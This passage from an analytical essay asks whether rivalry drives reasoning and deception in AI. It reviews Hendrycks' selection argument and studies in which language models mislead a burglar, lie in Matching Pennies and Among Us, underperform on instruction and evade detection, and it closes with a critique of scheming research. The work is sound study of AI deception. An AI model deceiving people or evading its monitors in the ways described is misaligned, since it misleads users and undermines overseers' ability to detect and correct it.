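The rivalry missing from most training may return once companies start competing to sell AI. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection can occur without genes or biology wherever three conditions hold: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out these conditions, and AI systems can meet all three, since developers produce many versions, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

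Hendrycks expects this process to favour deception. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, and will sometimes make more money. Companies that use such agents may therefore outcompete companies whose agents must obey the law. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the agent wanting to survive.

An invented example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose 1% of the agents on the market are deceptive, and that deception gets them copied 5% more often than honest agents in each round of development. The ratio of deceptive to honest agents grows by a factor of 1.05 per round, so they will be equally common after

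ln 99 ÷ ln 1.05 ≈ 94 rounds.

If customers also detect and abandon one deceptive agent in ten each round, the factor becomes 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945, and the deceptive agents die out. As in McNally and Jackson's game, the outcome depends on how often deception succeeds.

The longer, philosophical version of *The Selfish Machine* replies to Hendrycks that selection controlled by people is more like domestication than evolution in the wild. Breeders made dogs tame by choosing which ones reproduced, and customers and developers may likewise prefer obedient machines. The objection is serious as long as people choose which systems to copy and can see what they are choosing. It would lose its force if AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision.

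Selecting AI models for honesty can also go wrong. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) points out that when people try to destroy pests or bacteria, those best at escaping survive to reproduce. Similarly, if developers discard every model they catch deceiving them, they will keep the honest ones and any that deceive too well to be caught.

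## What do trained models show about reasoning and deception?

Humphrey admitted at the end of his 1976 paper that nobody could yet test his main claim properly. Researchers had no agreed way to measure either social complexity or intelligence, and much of the evidence was anecdotal. He therefore proposed testing social skill by having subjects interact with a programmed partner, and he expected this test to measure high-level intelligence too.

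Versions of this test are easy to run with language models, because a model can play the subject, the partner or both. Researchers can also change how a model is trained and see whether its social and nonsocial skills change together, which Humphrey could not do with monkeys. If skill at deception requires a history of rivalry, models that never competed with anyone should be bad at it. If practice at outwitting others improves thinking in general, it should also make a model better at mathematics.

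### Tricking a burglar

*Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023) tested ten language models on short stories that ended in a choice. In one, a burglar asks which of two rooms contains a valuable object, and the model has to recommend a room while trying to protect the object. In a harder version, the burglar expects a trick and will go to whichever room the model does not recommend, so the model can mislead him only by recommending the room that contains the object. In another pair of stories, the model has to decide which of two boxes to label as valuable.

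The table shows how often two of the models misled the burglar, out of 240 versions of each story.

| Story | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms, burglar suspects nothing | 90% | 98% | – |
| Boxes, burglar suspects nothing | 98% | 100% | – |
| Rooms, burglar expects a trick | 6% | 12% | 70% |
| Boxes, burglar expects a trick | 3% | 62% | 73% |

Older models such as GPT-2 scored about 50%, which is what guessing would give. The scores of 3% to 12% are lower than guessing would give because the models nearly always told the simple lie in those stories, as if the burglar had no suspicions. GPT-4 did much better at the rooms story when prompted to think through what each person knew and intended.

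The low scores date from 2023, so they don't show what later models can do. It matters more that the skill appeared at all, because developers had trained these models mainly to predict text and to give answers that people rated highly, with no rival learning to detect their deception. Hagendorff suggests that the models learned from descriptions of deception in their training text.

A correct answer might also come from memory. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a theory of mind test in which a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 could predict that the person would wrongly believe the bag held chocolate, but in many examples it predicted the same belief when the bag was transparent. Hagendorff wrote new stories so that models couldn't rely on memory, though they were structured like well-known tests such as the one with Sally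 and Anne. Failures can also be misleading, because other researchers corrected many of the errors about transparent bags by stating that a person can see what is inside. The models may have known too little about bags rather than about beliefs.

The burglar stories gave the model a reason to deceive, so they measure its ability to do so. When Hagendorff removed the burglar and any reason to mislead, the two models still chose the misleading answer in 17% of cases. He then added a preamble designed to induce Machiavellianism, which asked the model to imagine rivals and describe unethical ways of beating them. GPT-4's rate of misleading answers in the rooms story rose from 0.4% to 60%. The preamble also discouraged the model from refusing, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the Machiavellian content.

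### Lying without being asked

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, tested whether models deceive when nobody suggests it. They used the game Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose A or B. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The model chose first, in secret, and then sent a message to the other player before that player chose. A model that had chosen A could win by claiming to have chosen B, if the other player believed it.

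The researchers compared this with three situations in which a false message would be less useful: a cooperative game, a game in which nobody could earn points, and Matching Pennies with the other player choosing first. They ran 144 trials of each with 18 models. A person who did not know which condition each message came from then classified its claim, and a language model served as a second rater.

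All 18 models misreported their choices at least sometimes. In the standard game, eleven misreported significantly more often than when nobody could earn points, eleven more often than when the other player had already chosen, and only four more often than in the cooperative game. The comparison of playing order is the most informative because the points stayed the same and only the usefulness of a lie changed. A reminder that lying is morally wrong significantly reduced deception in eight models. It eliminated deception in GPT-4, but Llama 3 70B continued to deceive at a fairly high rate.

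Even the most deceptive models lied only about half the time. This is the best policy against a clever opponent, so it is not necessarily a sign of restraint. If a player lies in 90% of its messages, an opponent who knows this can believe the opposite of every message and be right 90% of the time. The messages are useless to the opponent only when half of them are false. Taylor and Bergen mention that the models may have reasoned this way, but say they would need much stronger evidence to conclude that they did.

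Taylor and Bergen also tested whether models that reason better adjust their lying more to the situation. For 17 of the models, they calculated how much more often each one lied in the standard game than in each comparison, then correlated this difference with scores on two reasoning tests. One test concerned cause and effect, and the other was a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth. All six correlations were positive, and Taylor and Bergen count four of them, between 0.53 and 0.59, as significant. (They print p = 0.12 for one of the four, which is probably a misprint for 0.012.) None of the six would remain significant under a strict correction for multiple comparisons, which would require p to be below about 0.008.

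Pairs of related models provide better evidence. Qwen 3 30B has an ordinary version and a "thinking" version with extra training in reasoning, and Mistral Small has a similar counterpart called Magistral. In both pairs, the reasoning version lied far more in the standard game, and its lying depended more on whether a lie would help. The models in each pair are alike in many ways, but the reasoning versions also received more training overall. Size alone does not seem to explain the pattern, since deception did not rise steadily with size within the Gemma 3 family.

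Taylor and Bergen use a definition of deception, based on Robert Mitchell's work on animals, that does not require an intention to deceive. Their results therefore show how models behave in a simple game, but not whether anything like a plan produces that behavior. *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (2025) also reports that models strategically deceive one another without being explicitly prompted to.

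### Impostors and crewmates

Games with hidden roles are closer to the long, changing encounters that Humphrey had in mind. In *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023), GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played a murder game in which the survivors discuss each killing and vote to banish a suspect. The more advanced model killed more effectively in 18 of 24 comparisons. The models' other actions did not seem to explain this advantage, so O'Gara attributes it to more persuasive talk.

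In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had 18 models play a text version of a popular video game, for 2,054 games in total. Five crewmates try to finish their tasks or vote out two impostors, who try to kill the crewmates without being identified. The researchers gave the models the rules but no examples or advice on how to deceive.

They rated each model in the same way as chess players. If an impostor has a rating I and the crewmates have an average rating C, the impostor's expected chance of winning is

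1 ÷ (1 + 10^((C − I)/400)).

An impostor rated 200 points above the crewmates should win about 76% of the time. A model's rating rises when it wins and falls when it loses, and changes more when the result is unexpected. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso call a model's rating as an impostor its deception rating, and its rating as a crewmate its detection rating.

Models trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had much higher deception ratings than the other models but about the same detection ratings. This is surprising if reasoning and social skill are a single ability, since finding an impostor also requires reasoning about what others know. In Wright, Berry and Bird's experiment with people, good liars were also good at spotting lies.

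The design of the game may explain some of the contrast. There are two impostors and five crewmates, so a skilled crewmate has less influence on whether its side wins than a skilled impostor does. Detection ratings would therefore vary less than deception ratings even if the models differed equally in both skills.

Winning as an impostor is also an imperfect measure of deception, because a model can win by moving and killing efficiently. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed the conversations in 1,100 games of Among Us. Impostors mostly equivocated and seldom lied outright. They did so more under pressure from other players, but it rarely helped them win. The models that won most may therefore not have been the ones that deceived best.

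Mirakhor (2026) addresses this problem with a benchmark covering 21 model families and more than 8,700 games. Players report their beliefs at fixed points during each meeting, so researchers can measure whether an impostor's words changed those beliefs, separately from who won. *Lies We Can See* (2026) sets the game in a three-dimensional world, where models can also mislead others by how they move, as Kummer's baboon may have done behind her rock.

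These studies show fairly clearly that models can become skilled at deception without social competition in training, at least when they are trained on human writing. Training in reasoning probably increases this skill, though researchers have not yet separated its effect from that of the other improvements in newer models.

### Does bluffing make a better mathematician?

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested the reverse effect by having language models play games against themselves and then giving them mathematics problems. The games were noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck and deals each player one card. A player with the worst card can still bluff by betting as if it were the best.

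In every game, one model played both sides and received a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Training made the model more likely to repeat choices that led to wins. Its opponent improved as it did, so the model faced a version of Humphrey's ratchet.

One side often has an advantage, so the training method subtracted a running average of the reward for each role in each game from the result. If the first player in noughts and crosses averages 0.4 and the second averages −0.4, a win worth 1 counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this adjustment, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its benchmark scores dropped.

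The table shows average scores on eight tests, six in mathematics and two covering science and general academic knowledge. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
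| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play on poker alone raised the smallest Qwen model's benchmark score to 43.4, accounting for most of its total gain. Training against random opponents didn't help, and training against a fixed opponent helped less than self-play. A model trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning no games to winning 62.5% of them, but its benchmark scores levelled off. Liu and colleagues infer that it had learned to exploit one opponent's weaknesses.

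They also used another language model to look for habits of reasoning that carried over from games to mathematics. Late in training, models worked through a problem case by case in 72% of their games and 71% of their mathematics solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, as we would expect, since few mathematics problems involve betting.

The first three models in the table were base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions reliably. Some of their improvement may come from learning to do so, and it isn't clear that outwitting an opponent trains general intelligence. Before training, the base model won 17.5% of its games of noughts and crosses against Gemini 2.0 Flash, fewer than the 24.5% that random moves would win. After training on noughts and crosses alone, its win rate at Pig Dice, a game it had not practised, rose from 0.2%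 to 97.6%. A jump that large in a dice game suggests that the model had previously failed to play properly.

The same comparison makes it doubtful that bluffing was the important factor. Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on an unfamiliar game, Truth and Deception, against the same opponent.

| Model | Games of Truth and Deception won |
|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% |
| Trained on noughts and crosses | 79.9% |
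| Trained on Kuhn poker | 81.6% |
| Trained on negotiation | 82.8% |
| Ordinary instruction-tuned version, no game training | 75.5% |

Practising noughts and crosses, which has no hidden information to bluff about, improved play in a deception game almost as much as practising poker did, and ordinary instruction tuning came close. The two models in the first table that were already instruction-tuned gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points from self-play.

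The experiment also had no comparison group that practised alone on problems that got harder as it improved. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work, ViGaL, in which practising single-player visual games also improved a model's mathematics. A rival may therefore be a convenient but unnecessary source of suitably difficult problems.

Several projects build on this method. *Stratagem* (2026) modifies SPIRAL's self-play to try to teach reasoning that transfers better. *GameSmith* (2026) includes some of the missing controls. Its models learn from the same teacher and the same amount of text, but the text comes from newly invented games, SPIRAL's three games, logic and mathematics problems, or games with the reasoning removed. If the logic and mathematics problems helped as much as the games, we would have little reason to think games were special. Adding self-play then makes it possible to separate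 the benefit of competing from the benefit of reading about games.

### When several players have hidden loyalties

Two-player games leave out much of primate social life, including alliances. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about SPIRAL and related work, none of which involved hidden teams. It examines what a model learns from winning and losing in larger groups, and whether the gains carry over to games the model has never played.

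*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) finds that training on final results alone does not reliably produce a general ability to work out who is on which side. A player may reason well and still lose because its allies voted badly, so the result is weak evidence of which choices the model should repeat. Training improved social reasoning, but the improvement depended on what the researchers rewarded, and they recommend training the component skills of social reasoning separately.

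Natural selection favors animals that leave more surviving offspring. That number is at least as crude a measure of social skill as the result of a game, and it also depends on disease, food and luck. Selection can still work with such a weak signal because it acts on many animals over many generations. So a short training run that fails to produce social insight is poor evidence that rivalry could not have produced it in primates.

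*Breaking the Impasse* (2026) trains separate models on three social language games, then tests them on mathematics and science questions to see whether the benefits extend beyond the games. It reports the average result for the three models. To find out whether social content matters, we would also want to know whether the most social game helped most.

### Mathematics without an opponent

Mathematics is a good test of whether a reasoner needs rivals, because a theorem does not change in response to attempts to prove it. Keller and Eisenmann describe AlphaProof, a system that used reinforcement learning to write formal proofs and reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Language models reached gold-medal standard in 2025, and in 2026 AI systems solved open problems in research mathematics, including some famous ones.

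A program that checks proofs can provide the reward for this kind of learning. It accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones, and social manipulation cannot change the result. This is strong evidence against the idea that high-level reasoning can develop only through competition with other minds. Developers seldom publish full details of how they trained their strongest systems, so self-play may have contributed to some of the results, but the task doesn't require it.

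The models' success in mathematics does not refute Humphrey's claim about primates, because he was explaining how intelligence evolved in animals that had only their companions to challenge them. It also does not show what a mind without any social history could do, because these models learned first from human text. Their ability could be a general one that owes nothing to social life, or one that evolved socially in humans and that the models acquired from that text.

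### Washoe, Nim and the scheming machine

Behaviour that looked human has misled primatologists before. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", or covertly and strategically pursuing goals people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Its authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

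Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which became famous as an invented name. But nobody had worked out how often an apt combination would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped for similar success with a chimpanzee called Nim, recorded every session and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and repeatedly asked for an orange.

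Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming often makes the same mistakes, the first of which is relying on anecdotes. Critics objected to Whiten and Byrne's records for the same reason in 1988. In a much-repeated story, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker on a gig website would solve a visual puzzle for it. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using the website and did the browsing.

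They also find that many experiments lack a proper control. In one influential study, models deliberately underperformed on a test, but the researchers had told them to, so the result might show only that models follow instructions. Another study counted unexpected chess moves as cheating, although such a move could simply be a bad one.

Their third complaint is that researchers have no agreed theory of what would count as scheming, so a menacing story can take the place of one. If a prompt told a model to recommend one dessert but also mentioned that another was better, nobody would be alarmed if the model wavered between them. Summerfield and colleagues argue that some frightening results likewise involve two conflicting instructions, but with a more sinister plot.

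Finally, they object to describing models as "willing" or "pretending" without good evidence. A model can play many characters, much as an actor can play a gangster without being likely to commit crimes offstage. In their view, a model deceives only if it misleads someone while privately keeping an accurate record of the truth.

Researchers in the field accepted much of this, especially the need for controls when estimating how often a model would misbehave. But they replied that one example can be enough for other purposes. One clear violation disproves a developer's belief that a model always follows its rules. A single case can also be evidence of ability if the plan is sophisticated enough that it is unlikely to be a random error.

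They were less sympathetic about language. It is hard to define strategic deception without mentioning what the deceiver believes and what it wants the other to believe. If a model plays a character, we can describe that character's beliefs and aims, and the most important character is the assistant that people normally talk to. This is a good answer to the comparison with an actor, because an actor leaves the role at the end of the evening, while the assistant stays in its role whenever people use it.

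Even with this reply, researchers still need to show that a model represents the truth while misleading someone. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso offer some evidence. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of the model Phi-4 while it was instructed to be honest or dishonest. Given one deceptive and one honest output from the game Among Us, the classifier would rank the deceptive one as more deceptive over 95% of the time. But in this game, being deceptive and being an impostor almost always went together, so the classifier may have detected the role instead.

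Some evaluators share the worry about mixing ability with inclination. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, says in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* that its tests measure both in a way that is "hard to disentangle". It also expects the most capable models to recognise increasingly often that they are being tested. The essay *scheming evals mislead in both directions* argues that a single score is unsafe to report on its own, because some errors are found only when a person reads what the model did. Terrace's counting is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because someone also has to check what was counted.

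Taylor and Bergen's experiment avoids several of these faults. They published their predictions beforehand, did not tell any model to deceive, and varied whether a lie could help. Their game is far simpler than the situations that worry safety researchers, but its results are easier to interpret than results from an elaborate story.

### How to separate the explanations

None of these studies can show whether reasoning and deception depend on the same mechanisms, because newer models usually have more human text, more computing power and more training of every kind. Any of these could improve both skills at once. An experiment would have to vary the text a model is trained on separately from the tasks it is trained to do.

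Researchers could train some small models from scratch on ordinary writing and others only on formal mathematics, computer code without comments, and records of physical processes. They would then divide each set into three groups and give every group the same amount of practice. One group would solve puzzles that became harder as it improved, another would play a competitive game with no hidden information, and the third would play a game that rewards bluffing. Each group would need several models with different random starting points, because a single model, like a single animal, may not be typical.

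All the models would then attempt unfamiliar mathematics problems and take a version of Humphrey's test. Models that had read no ordinary text could not hold a conversation, so the test would need simple signals, like the pointing in Woodruff and Premack's experiment. The model would indicate one of two boxes to a programmed partner that became more suspicious when misled. In half the trials, the partner would choose before seeing the signal, as in Taylor and Bergen's control, so deception could not help.

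| If this explanation is right | We would expect |
|---|---|
| Outwitting others trains general reasoning | The bluffing groups do best at mathematics, whatever they read |
| Any suitably difficult practice trains reasoning | All three groups improve about equally at mathematics |
| Models learn deception from human text | Models that read ordinary writing deceive better, whatever they practised |
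| Reasoning and deception share machinery | Puzzle practice improves deception even in models that read nothing about people |

More than one of these could be true. The last row matters most for the argument that capable AI will be good at manipulation. A negative result would be harder to interpret, since small models might not develop an ability that appears in larger ones. It would also be difficult to remove every trace of social life from the text, because people wrote the mathematics and the code.
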